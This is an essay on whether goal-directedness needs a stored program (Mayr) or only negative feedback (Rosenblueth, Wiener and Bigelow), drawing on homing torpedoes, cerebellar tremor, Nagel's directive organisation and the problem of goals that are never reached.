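# Does goal-directedness need a goal stored in a program, or is negative feedback enough?

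## What the two accounts disagree about

Behaviour is goal-directed if it is directed at an end, rather than merely having a last stage. Migrating birds and homing torpedoes both look like examples, and philosophers, biologists and engineers have argued since the 1940s about what makes them so. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, attributes goal-directedness to negative feedback, in which a departure from some value produces a change that reduces the departure. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he argued that feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise, but that the goal itself comes from a program that exists before the behaviour starts.

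The two accounts disagree about what justifies saying that something acts "in order to" reach a goal. People say that a cat runs in order to catch a mouse, but nobody says that a stone rolls downhill in order to reach the valley. A physicist could describe either path. However, the cat goes round a log in its way and swerves when the mouse does, while a stone that meets a log stops against it.

### The problem of backward causation

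Those words explain something earlier by something later. The cat is running now, and the catch will come ten seconds from now, if at all. If the catch explained the running as a push explains a fall, a future event would have to move the cat's legs now, but causes do not come after their effects. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought this puzzle had discredited teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. Scientists had rightly rejected backward causation, they thought, but had also rejected the useful idea of purpose. Aristotle, who is often unfairly blamed for the idea of backward causation, distinguished final causes (what a thing is for) from efficient causes (what brings it about). Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, finds nothing in Aristotle to suggest that ends work backwards in time.

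If cats have minds, we can explain why a cat chases a mouse without a backward cause, because the cat wants the mouse before it starts running. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel considered this solution in 1977 but rejected it as a general account because it cannot cover organisms that have no beliefs or intentions, as Okasha (2022) relates in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Nagel's example was a tadpole growing into a frog. Whatever in the tadpole's genetic material leads to the frog is not much like a desire. Mayr, like Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in 1943, wanted an account that would work without a mind.

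The feedback account came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits it with leading Wiener to think of purpose as the narrowing of a gap between the present state and an intended one. Accordingly, in the 1943 definition, the margin of error between an object and its goal at a given moment controls what the object does. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided the problem of a future goal causing present behavior by declining to talk about causes. They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, and described purposefulness in their sense as "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They did not need to set causality aside entirely, because every cause in a feedback loop precedes its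 effect. When a cat chases a mouse, light from the mouse reaches the cat's eye before the cat turns, and the cat turns before it next glimpses the mouse. But the loop does not explain why a distance between this cat and this mouse should count as an error.

Mayr answered the causal question with the idea of a program, which he defined as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program is material and exists before the process begins. The goal therefore "does not lie in the future, but is coded in the program", and the cat acts because of something already inside it when the mouse appears. This is ordinary forward causation. However, the account depends on something that biologists mostly could not inspect, and Mayr conceded that they infer the program from the animal's behaviour.

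Both accounts deny that a falling stone is goal-directed, but for different reasons. Rosenblueth and colleagues require a purposeful object to supply the energy for its own behaviour, which the stone does not do. Mayr calls the stone's fall "teleomatic", his word for a process that reaches its end state through natural law alone.

### Four questions

Some of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one:

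- What starts the behaviour?
- What fixes its end?
- What corrects errors on the way?
- Does anything inside the system represent the end?

These questions have very different answers for a target-seeking torpedo, one of the machines in the 1943 paper. A crew starts it by firing it, but engineers determined what it would seek months earlier, when they chose the sensor and wired it to the rudder. Signals from the target correct its course. Two people could agree about every wire and still disagree about whether some voltage in its circuits represents the ship. The answers are different again for Mayr's example of a gosling. The bird inherits a readiness to follow, early experience determines what it will follow, and its eyes and ears then keep it on the trail.

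The two sides look less directly opposed when the questions are separated. Rosenblueth and colleagues have a good answer to the question about correction. Mayr's most direct remark against feedback is about how behaviour starts. He wrote that goal-seeking behaviour is marked by the existence of mechanisms that initiate it, not of mechanisms that improve its precision. One can accept both statements. A mechanism that starts behaviour also doesn't supply a goal by itself, since a loud noise can make a dog run without determining where it runs.

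The two accounts disagree mainly about what sets the goal. Mayr held that the program contains a blueprint of the goal as well as instructions for using it. If a feedback loop can set its own target value, that blueprint is unnecessary. If it cannot, the 1943 definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues assumes what makes the behaviour goal-directed. They say that when we lift a glass of water, we choose a purpose and not a set of muscle movements; we "trip the purpose" and the movements follow. The purpose is therefore already in place when feedback takes over, and they do not say what put it there.

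Mayr did not mean his talk of a blueprint to answer the question about representation as well. Okasha explains that Mayr called an animal "purposive" only if it has a mental representation of its goal and acts to attain it, which he thought was common among mammals and birds. Most programmed behaviour needs no such representation. An instruction can lead to an end without representing it, just as the directions "left, then second right" can lead someone to a station without mentioning it.

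### Goal and function

A goal is easily confused with a function, which is roughly what a thing is for. A stag's antlers have a function, but Okasha points out that it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity or a process. A clock also serves its designer's purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that its performance is purposeful, since there is no final condition toward which it works. Goals and functions are harder to distinguish in behaviour. Saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates is almost the same as saying that this is the dance's goal.

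In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright offered a case in which the goal of a behaviour differs from its function. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Wright said that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. He said that its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. According to Okasha, light is the main cue that the plankton respond to, but natural selection probably favoured the movement for some other benefit correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Wright's main point still holds, because the function can still be something that merely goes along with the goal.

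Wright had also said that the function might be a later consequence of the goal, and on this Okasha is more doubtful. Let the behaviour *b* bring about the goal *g*, and let *g* bring about a benefit *c*:

*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* helps the animal to survive and reproduce, then so does *g*, because *g* produces *c*. We could therefore equally well call *g* or *c* the function of *b*, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. So one can always treat goal and function as the same when they lie along a single causal chain. They differ only when the benefit accompanies the goal without being caused by it, as safety from predators accompanies dim light.

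The difference between an animal's goal and its evolutionary benefit matters for the dispute because each requires different evidence. An experiment with a tank and a lamp can show what the plankton's movement tracks, but not why natural selection preserved it. The plankton follow light, and the benefit is probably escape from predators, so inferring their goal from the benefit would be a mistake. Mayr's view that selection constantly adjusts each program according to the value of the end point it achieves makes that mistake tempting. Mayr avoided the word "function" when discussing such benefits, because biologists use it both for the working of an organ and for its role in the animal's life.

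### The word "teleonomy"

The philosopher Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things, according to von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By the mid-twentieth century the word had become associated with ideas that biologists wanted to avoid, including vital forces and the idea that evolution heads toward a predetermined result. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead, so that biologists could recognise and describe a system's direction without implying that the end itself brings anything about.

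Pittendrigh told Mayr in a letter that he had invented the term "teleonomic", and most biologists believed him. Hennig traces the adjective to the personality psychologist Floyd Allport in 1937. Allport objected to colleagues who treated traits such as aggressiveness as causes inside a person. He proposed describing the purposes the person seems to be trying to carry out instead. Both Allport and Pittendrigh used the word to describe behavior, not to explain its cause. Saying that a squirrel is gathering nuts describes what it does by its end, but leaves open what makes the squirrel gather them.

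Later biologists used the word "teleonomy" in different senses. George Williams used it for the scientific study of adaptation, while Jacques Monod applied it to living things as beings whose objective is to preserve and multiply their species. Mayr complained, with some justice, that Pittendrigh had never defined it rigorously, and he defined a teleonomic process or behaviour as one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. This is narrower than Pittendrigh's sense in two ways. It covers only processes and behaviour, so the circulation of the blood qualifies but the heart does not. It also requires that the goal-directedness be caused by a program.

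Hennig objects to Mayr's restricting "teleonomic" to processes caused by a program. Under that definition, teleonomic processes owe their direction to a program by definition, and a critic who doubts it must be talking about some other kind of process. Pittendrigh's looser use of the word would have let Wiener and Mayr agree that a cat's chase is teleonomic and then argue about what was going on inside the cat. The objection is sound, but the problem is easy to fix, because Mayr himself calls "goal-directed" a strictly descriptive term. The cat's chase is goal-directed whatever explains it, and calling it teleonomic in Mayr's sense adds the claim that a program does.

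### Chronology

- 1943: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow equate teleological behaviour with behaviour under the control of negative feedback.
- 1950: The philosopher Richard Taylor attacks the definition for admitting too much. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, reply in October, and Taylor answers them.
- 1958: Pittendrigh introduces "teleonomic" into biology.
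- 1961: Mayr takes up the word and restricts it to systems that operate on the basis of a program.
- 1974: Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic*, works the idea out at length. He also suggests extending the word to human artefacts, such as loaded dice, that someone has fixed so as to secure a wanted result.
- 1977: Nagel distinguishes three views of goal-directedness, which tie it to intentions, to programs or to the organisation of a system's parts. He rejects Mayr's view and defends the last of these, which Okasha regards as essentially the cybernetic one.
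- 1992: Mayr restates his position and takes back the extension to artefacts, which he now counts as mere analogues. That rules out the torpedo, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had put forward as an intrinsically purposeful machine.

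## The 1943 account: purpose as control by negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues spend much of their seven-page paper classifying behaviour. They first separate purposeful behaviour from the rest, then use negative feedback to distinguish one kind of purposeful behaviour. This order affects what they can claim about negative feedback.

### Behaviour seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues look only at an object's inputs (outside events that change it) and outputs (changes it produces in its surroundings). They call this approach "behavioristic" and contrast it with a "functional" study, meaning a study of the object's internal organisation, regardless of its purpose.

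The method describes a cat and a torpedo in the same words, although the two have little in common inside. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, while the electrical machines of the time could already run at a million. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the comparison is only between the cat's relation to its mouse and the torpedo's relation to its ship, and doesn't require cats to resemble torpedoes in any other way.

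The 1943 account defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Because this covers nearly everything, the account first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive because its energy comes from the thrower. A soaring bird's is also passive because, although the bird steers, it draws its energy from the air.

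They then divide only active behaviour into purposeful and random. Oddly, this means that a vulture's soaring flight toward a carcass cannot be purposeful, however well the bird steers. Rosenblueth and Wiener lifted the restriction in 1950, and Nahas notes that their new class of passive purposeful behaviour included the movement of a compass. The vulture's flight can then count as purposeful, but they could no longer exclude a falling stone by its energy source alone.

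### Purposeful and random

The 1943 paper defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or in time, with another object or event. For a torpedo, that condition is hitting a ship.

Most machines, including clocks, fail the test, but a target-seeking torpedo passes. Engineers design a roulette wheel to favour no result. People can use a gun for a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, since they can just as well fire it at random.

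"May be interpreted" is still a weak test, because an observer can interpret almost anything as directed toward a goal. Taylor made roughly this objection in 1950. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves called the definition vague and "operationally largely meaningless", and defended the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Stimulating the motor regions of the cortex does not duplicate a voluntary movement. They explained that the stimulation triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

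If they were right, purpose is more than an observer's interpretation. But this evidence concerns the inside of a brain, and they had just excluded the internal workings of things from their method. They needed a sign of purpose that could be observed in the behaviour itself, and negative feedback was their best candidate.

### How a homing torpedo steers

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input. One example is an amplifier in which the returning signal adds to the original one, which is positive feedback and doesn't correct the output. Rosenblueth and colleagues based their account on the narrower, negative sense, in which signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it.

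In keeping with its method, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not describe the torpedo's internal mechanism. One example of such a mechanism is the American Mark 24, which sank its first submarine in May 1943, four months after the paper appeared. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of wartime homing torpedoes, it had four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle, at the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked sound, so a submarine to the right produced a stronger signal in the right hydrophone than in the left. A circuit amplified the two signals and subtracted one from the other, and the difference drove a motor that moved the rudder to steer toward the side with the stronger signal. As the torpedo turned toward the submarine, the difference shrank and the rudder straightened. The upper and lower hydrophones controlled depth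 in the same way.

Dickieson, whose group designed the electronics, writes in *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs* that the rudder turned in whichever direction would make the two side signals equal. The system used 21 vacuum tubes, none of which held a record of where the submarine was or what a submarine is.

Edwin Holt, who taught at Harvard, had imagined a very similar arrangement in 1915. In Nahas's retelling, a swimming creature has a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. It turns in circles with only this reflex, but swims toward the light if it has a second spot and fin arranged the opposite way. Holt concluded that purpose belongs to the behaviour of the whole animal toward some object around it, not to any single reflex.

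Members of Holt's school, which Nahas calls "purposive behaviorism", wanted to keep purpose in psychology without bringing in vital forces. Wiener took courses with Holt and with the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry at Harvard between 1911 and 1913, though Nahas concedes that the evidence of influence is limited and circumstantial. But the definitions are close, and both critics and supporters of cybernetics noticed this almost at once.

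Perry's doubt about Holt's view applies equally to the torpedo. A thermostat offsets a change in room temperature, but Perry thought it meant nothing to add that it does so *in order to* offset the change. He thought that only an animal that learns can be described in terms of means and ends. Something in the animal keeps it trying and determines what will count as success, and the animal adopts particular movements because they meet that standard. A quarter of a century before the 1943 paper, Perry was therefore asking where the standard comes from. The paper has no counterpart to this part of his theory.

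### When correction makes the error worse

Feedback can also make a machine miss. Suppose a torpedo points 40 degrees to one side of a stationary target and corrects its heading in steps, each of which removes a fraction *K* of the error. *K* is the gain of the loop. If the error before a step is *e*, the error after it is (1 − *K*)*e*. If the new error has the opposite sign, the torpedo now points to the other side of the target.

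| Gain *K* | Error in degrees, step by step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 |
| 1 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 |
| 2 | 40, −40, 40, −40 |
| 2.2 | 40, −48, 57.6, −69.1 |

At a gain of 0.5, the torpedo closes in smoothly. At 1.5, it overshoots each time but still settles. At 2.2, each correction is in the right direction but so large that the swings grow and the torpedo misses. The error dies away only if the gain, *K*, is between 0 and 2. A negative *K* gives positive feedback. With *K* = −0.5, for example, an error of 40 grows to 60 and then 90.

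Delay lowers the limit on the gain. If each correction uses the error from one step earlier, the new error is the present error minus *K* times the previous one. With up-to-date information, a gain of 1.2 works well, giving errors of 40, −8, 1.6. With information one step old (and an error of 40 in the first two readings), the same gain gives 40, −8, −56, −46.4, 20.8, 76.5. The torpedo has already swung past the target to −8 when the correction for the old error of 40 arrives and pushes it further out. In this loop the gain has to stay below 1. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant this kind of effect when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

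Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot like this when they try to pick something up. Rosenblueth answered that purpose tremor does, and that it often goes with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The 1943 paper describes such a patient carrying a glass of water to the mouth. The hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback used in purposeful movement.

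Wiener compared this patient with another, whose spinal cord had been damaged by syphilis. The second patient's legs are strong but send back almost no signals about their position, so the patient watches them while walking and falls over when blindfolded. The second patient's movement fails because the feedback loop has lost its signal, while the first patient's fails because the loop responds in the wrong proportion.

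Later experiments support the comparison but point to delay rather than excessive gain. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, found that the patients' feedback gain matched that of healthy people, but their responses lagged further behind the signal. Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, tested reaching in virtual reality. The patients' corrections came about 20 milliseconds later than the comparison group's, the anticipatory part of their movement came about 70 milliseconds later, and their gain was about a quarter lower. The two studies disagree about whether gain falls, but both found a longer delay, which can be enough to make a feedback loop oscillate, as the delayed torpedo shows.

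The tremor also bears on the dispute with Mayr. The patient is trying to drink throughout, and the paper says only that the purpose "will not be fulfilled". If a fault in the feedback loop can disrupt the pursuit of a purpose without removing the purpose, then the purpose probably does not come from the loop.

### Prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues also divide feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba's behaviour is non-predictive because it only follows whatever source it reacts to. Wartime acoustic torpedoes did much the same. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a study of how Allied ships could escape them, assumes as a first approximation that the torpedo always steers toward the noise, so its path curves when the ship is moving.

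A pursuer that doesn't predict its target's movement lags behind it. If the target's bearing shifts by 5 degrees between corrections and the gain is 0.5, the error just before each correction settles at 10 degrees, because the correction halves it to 5 and the target's movement then adds 5 back. Adding the expected 5 degrees to each correction would eliminate the lag. The cat does something like this when it runs toward where the mouse is going to be.

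The paper ranks predictions by how many paths they involve. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target also has to foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is harder still. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent gives it information about space but not time. The paper suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

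Prediction brings the object's internal structure back into the account. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that a machine that is to predict the path of a moving light needs both a light sensor and a structure adequate for interpreting what the sensor picks up. Wiener later described the error in duck shooting as the gap between the gun and the *anticipated* position of the duck. No signal can come from that position because the duck is not there yet, so the hunter's nervous system has to work it out.

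### Does every purpose need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but a few lines later they describe purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that a signal probably could not travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the strike. Another is a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, although it cannot sense light.

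Nahas thinks they use "feedback" in two senses: a loose one, in which a signal from the goal need only set off the act, and a strict one, in which signals must keep correcting the act until it ends. Their next sentence fits the loose sense, since it requires only that some signals from the goal direct the behaviour "at some time", and the snake did see the frog before it struck. But a single look is not negative feedback as they had just defined it, because no remaining error restrains the strike. The machine is a worse fit, because the person who set it received a signal from the target but the machine never did.

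Rosenblueth and colleagues do not suggest that the feedback loop includes corrections made after a failed attempt. Including them might save the sentence, since the person who aims the machine can see the lamp and adjust the aim after a miss, and a snake that misses can strike again. But with a wide enough loop, almost any successful act would count as feedback.

It is simpler to take the classification as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's considered view and the sentence as an overstatement. Purposeful behaviour is then the wider class, and "teleological" behaviour is the part of it that the remaining error controls. This reading fits the paper best, because they say near the end that they have restricted "teleological" in this way. But if the snake's strike is purposeful without feedback, then feedback is not what makes behaviour purposeful, and the 1943 paper is closer to Mayr's view than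 either side suggested. The strike is purposeful only because an observer may interpret it that way, a test they had already called vague. Requiring feedback would give them a sharper test, but they could then no longer call the snake's strike purposeful.

### Signals from the goal

For behaviour that feedback does control, the account requires very little inside the object. The guiding signals come from the ship or the mouse, which is already there. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says they come "from the goal", but strictly speaking this cannot be right, because it defines a goal as a final condition, and a collision that has not happened yet sends out no signals. The ship keeps supplying information about its position, so the torpedo only has to respond to a difference between the signals at two hydrophones. It needs no inner copy of the ship or of the collision.

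According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, Allied navies took advantage of this by towing noisemakers about 200 yards behind escort ships. The noisemakers were several times louder than a ship at the frequencies the torpedoes picked up. One type was a pair of steel bars that knocked together as water ran between them. A torpedo steering by sound would turn toward the bars, which resembled a ship only in their noise.

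External signals do not account for every case, though. Wiener wrote that when someone picks up a pencil, information about how far the hand still has to go comes mostly from the person's own muscles and joints. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting, and no object in the room signals the desired temperature. In both cases, part of what defines the error is inside the system, and the phrase "signals from the goal" obscures the question of how it got there.

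The designers and crew also chose the torpedo's target. The Mark 24 could home on a friendly propeller as well as on an enemy one, and a homing torpedo did once chase the British ship HMS *Biter*. According to the Naval Submarine League, the designers protected surface ships by adding a switch that turned off the homing whenever the torpedo rose above a depth of about 40 feet.

Rosenblueth and colleagues left such matters out deliberately. They expected a functional study to reveal deep differences between organisms and machines, and they did not think behaviour was all there was to know about either. Nahas interprets their remark that purpose is independent of causality in a similar way, assigning causes to the functional study and purposes to the behaviouristic one. On that reading, their method does not cover what gave a cat its interest in mice, because that question concerns the cat's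 internal workings and history.

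## End states that are not goals, and goals that are never reached

Every process that stops has a last stage, so a definition of goals based on observable behaviour has to explain why most last stages are not goals. A pendulum swings less and less until it hangs still. If a gust of wind sets it moving, it returns to the same place, which looks rather like pursuing a goal. The same definition also has to allow for goals that are never reached. A torpedo that misses its ship was still aimed at the ship, although it ended up somewhere else.

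### Taylor's pendulum and the car

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, used the pendulum against Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 definition, which requires a definite correlation with some other object or event. They never said what they meant by "correlation", so Taylor gave the word its ordinary meaning of some mutual relation between two things. Almost any resting place then meets the definition, since a pendulum at rest has a definite position relative to its hook and to the floor. Taylor also thought their definition of behaviour was too wide. Under it, a rock that never moves is behaving whenever something moves past it, because the rock has changed relative to its surroundings.

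*The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices from water clocks onward, quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a driver, and they evidently thought it would make none. An observer can test for the purpose the same way in both cases, by changing the situation and watching whether the car adjusts. If the man crosses the road and the car crosses after him, that is evidence that the car is pursuing him.

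They also accepted some odd consequences. The fair roulette wheel in the 1943 paper had no purpose, but they now counted a weighted one as purposeful. They said a machine's purpose could differ from its designer's. If a weapon reliably hunts down people its designer never meant to harm, then those people are its target.

The car example proves less than Rosenblueth and Wiener needed. They say at the start that the car is trying to run the man down, then ask only whether it matters who or what is driving. But a driver trying to return the man's dropped wallet might make the same turns until the last few metres. The example is a good argument for describing two cars the same way if they move the same way, but it gives no basis for choosing that description.

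Taylor's reply focused on this weakness. He doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate process's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, because any result the process produces could be named as its goal. For example, the car's journey also empties its fuel tank and wears down its tyres. He accepted Rosenblueth and Wiener's complaint that he had never said what he meant by purpose. On his account, behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires something and acts in a way the agent believes will bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

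This account excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the torpedo and the developing tadpole, so neither side of the later dispute could adopt it.

### Mayr's teleomatic processes

Mayr also thought the usual definitions were too broad. If a process is teleological whenever it persists toward an end point under varying conditions, he wrote, then a river is teleological because it flows into the ocean. He classed such processes as teleomatic. Some end when a potential is used up, as when hot iron cools to room temperature. Others end when an obstacle stops them, as when a falling stone hits the ground.

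Mayr blamed part of the confusion on the Greek word *telos*, which philosophers had used both for a goal and for the mere end of a process. The adult animal is the *telos* of a fertilised egg in the sense of a goal, whereas a rainstorm has a *telos* only in the sense that it eventually stops. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had already suggested a separate word, "finious", for the tendency of inorganic processes toward a final state.

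Nagel and the philosopher Eve-Marie Engels questioned where Mayr drew the line between programmed and unprogrammed processes. Engels asked why we should not say that a stone is programmed to fall, since we can predict that it will fall when dropped. Nagel made the same point about radioactive decay. Mayr replied that if a falling stone kills someone, Engels would have to say that it was programmed to kill. This is a poor reply, because people who believe in migration programs don't have to say that a migrating bird that flies into a window was programmed to hit the glass.

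Mayr's better argument is that programs, unlike laws of nature, can differ between species or even individuals. Every lump of uranium decays according to the same law. His classification excludes the river and the iron, but it does not repair a definition based on behaviour, because to use it we must already know whether a process has a program behind it. In a doubtful case, we would have to infer the program from the behaviour that left us in doubt. Nagel objected to programs partly for this reason, and looked for a distinction that an observer could make.

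### Plasticity, persistence and independence

The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* sets out the rules that the biologist E. S. Russell gave in 1945 for recognising directed activity. One is that an organism may reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points, so the end state is more constant than the method of reaching it. Another is that activity stops when the organism reaches the goal. For example, a rat that has had enough of a particular food eats no more of it until the need returns.

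The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Nagel turned observations like these into definitions. A system is *plastic* with respect to a state if it can reach that state from different starting points or by different paths. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state.

Nagel made this more exact. In his account, a system is in state *G*, and variables *A*, *B* and *C* describe the condition of its parts. He called a change in *A* a primary variation if it would take the system out of *G* when *B* and *C* stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" toward *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, *B* and *C* change so that the system stays in *G* or heads back to it. The more primary variations it can compensate for, the more directively organised it is. The definition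 doesn't refer to wants, purposes or programs, so if it works, it explains goals in purely causal terms.

A marble in a bowl satisfies Nagel's first two requirements without being goal-directed, so he added a third, which he took from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. It requires the variables to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

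### The marble and the blood

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls down, crosses the bottom a few times and settles there, so it is plastic. If someone flicks it, it comes back, so it is persistent as well, although a hard enough flick will send it over the rim. To test for independence, compare the marble's displacement with the force that pulls it back. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force is

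*F* = −(*mg*/*R*)*x*

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *R* the bowl's radius of curvature and *x* the marble's distance from the bottom. Doubling the distance doubles the force. For any given distance only one force is possible, so the two are not independent and the marble fails the third test, as Nagel wanted.

His example of a real goal-directed system was the regulation of water in the blood, which he simplified from the work of the physiologist Walter Cannon. Water makes up about 90% of the blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. The system is plastic because the blood can return to 90% water after a person drinks or sweats too much.

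To see its persistence, suppose that the muscles release 2 units of water an hour and the kidneys remove 2. The person then starts drinking, which adds 3 units an hour. This is a primary variation, because the level would keep rising if nothing else changed. If the kidneys now remove 4 units an hour and the muscles release only 1, 4 units enter the blood each hour and 4 leave, so the level stops rising. The system also seems to pass the third test, because the kidneys and muscles are separate organs and no law of nature prevents the kidneys from removing 4 units while the muscles release 2.

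However, we compared a disturbance with the response to it for the marble, but one response with another for the blood. If we compare disturbance with response in both cases, the blood fails the test as well. In a healthy body, the rate at which the kidneys work depends on how much water the blood contains, just as the force on the marble depends on its distance from the bottom. If the kidneys' rate were independent of the blood's water content, the body could not regulate its water.

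The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised Nagel along these lines, and in 1977 Nagel answered with the example of the Watt governor. The governor's spinning arms spread out as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Nagel concluded that we should ask whether the variables would be independent without the dependence that the system itself creates.

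Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that the bowl passes this test too. If someone shatters the bowl, pushing the marble to one side no longer produces a force that brings it back. The link between disturbance and response therefore depended on the structure of the bowl, just as the engine's link depended on the governor. Bedau tries out several readings of Nagel's requirement, and none of them gives the right answer for every case:

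| What has to be independent | Marbles and pendulums | Water in the blood |
|---|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | A simple pendulum fails, but one on a rubber band that stretches with temperature passes | Passes |
| Two restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes | Passes |
| Two restoring forces that are also coordinated | The magnetic pendulum fails | Fails, because kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
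| The disturbing and the restoring forces | Fail | Fails |
| The same, ignoring any dependence due to the system's own structure | Pass | Passes |

Another proposal is that, in a goal-directed system, the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs on a rubber band over an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are very indirect, but the pendulum is still not goal-directed.

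Nagel's defenders could point to a difference between the governor and the bowl. The governor's arms can still vary in their spread after someone disconnects them, whereas a marble among the pieces of a broken bowl has no restoring force left to vary. The governor is a separate part that responds to the engine's speed and acts on the steam supply, and the bowl has no such part. I think this difference is real, but we find it by taking the machine apart, so the third requirement can separate the marble from the blood only if it stops being a test of behaviour.

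The 1943 requirement that a purposeful object supply its own energy rules out the marble, because the flick that pushes the marble up the side also provides the energy that brings it back. A steam engine's corrections, by contrast, draw their energy from its boiler. But the requirement does not rule out a candle flame, which burns its own wax and regains its shape after a draught, even though that shape is not a goal either.

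Nagel refused to count the marble as even slightly goal-directed, although he allowed for degrees. If it qualified, so would almost every process that restores an equilibrium, including a leaking water tank that settles at a steady level, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would have the wrong goal. For example, a thermostat that jams and holds a room at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener might not have objected to that conclusion, given what they said about the weapon.

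Bedau suggests that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour benefits no one and nothing. If an animal kept its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would now belong to a goal-directed system. Bedau attributes this change at least partly to the benefit. But the animal must also use the marble's position to move its muscles and correct its balance. Bedau answers that complexity alone is not enough, because a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goal. However, the solar system does not use the equilibrium system to correct anything, so the comparison does not show that the benefit makes the difference. Benefits are also a poor guide to which goal a system has. For example, the plankton follow light, and the benefit is that they avoid predators.

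### When the goal is missing

A salmon may swim toward a home stream that has dried up. Okasha uses this case to show why feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal, and no signals can come from a stream that no longer exists. Plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by several paths, cannot define it either, because no path leads the fish to the stream. Taylor had raised the problem of missing goals in his 1950 reply, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it from 1959 onward.

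A system can also have a goal and never reach it. A torpedo whose gain is too high receives signals from the ship throughout but never hits it. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) counts such machines among the failures that a behavioural definition has to cover, and asks how they differ from systems with no goal.

Braithwaite's approach offers a partial answer. Observers have seen many salmon reach their streams despite obstacles, so they can attribute the same goal to a salmon that behaves the same way but never arrives. This works reasonably well for salmon, but not for goals that nobody has ever reached. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by chemical means, and none succeeded, so observers could not have identified their goal from past successes.

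Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that markers of goals and environmental features, rather than the goals and features themselves, start and stop goal-directed actions. An action can therefore go ahead without its goal. For example, a short sequence of amino acids, normally a reliable sign of injury, activates the platelets that help blood clot. If the marker turns up without the injury, the platelets can act by mistake. Other organisms can exploit such markers through mimicry, much as Allied ships exploited the torpedo's response to noise. A salmon's journey can likewise begin with a marker unrelated to the present state of its stream.

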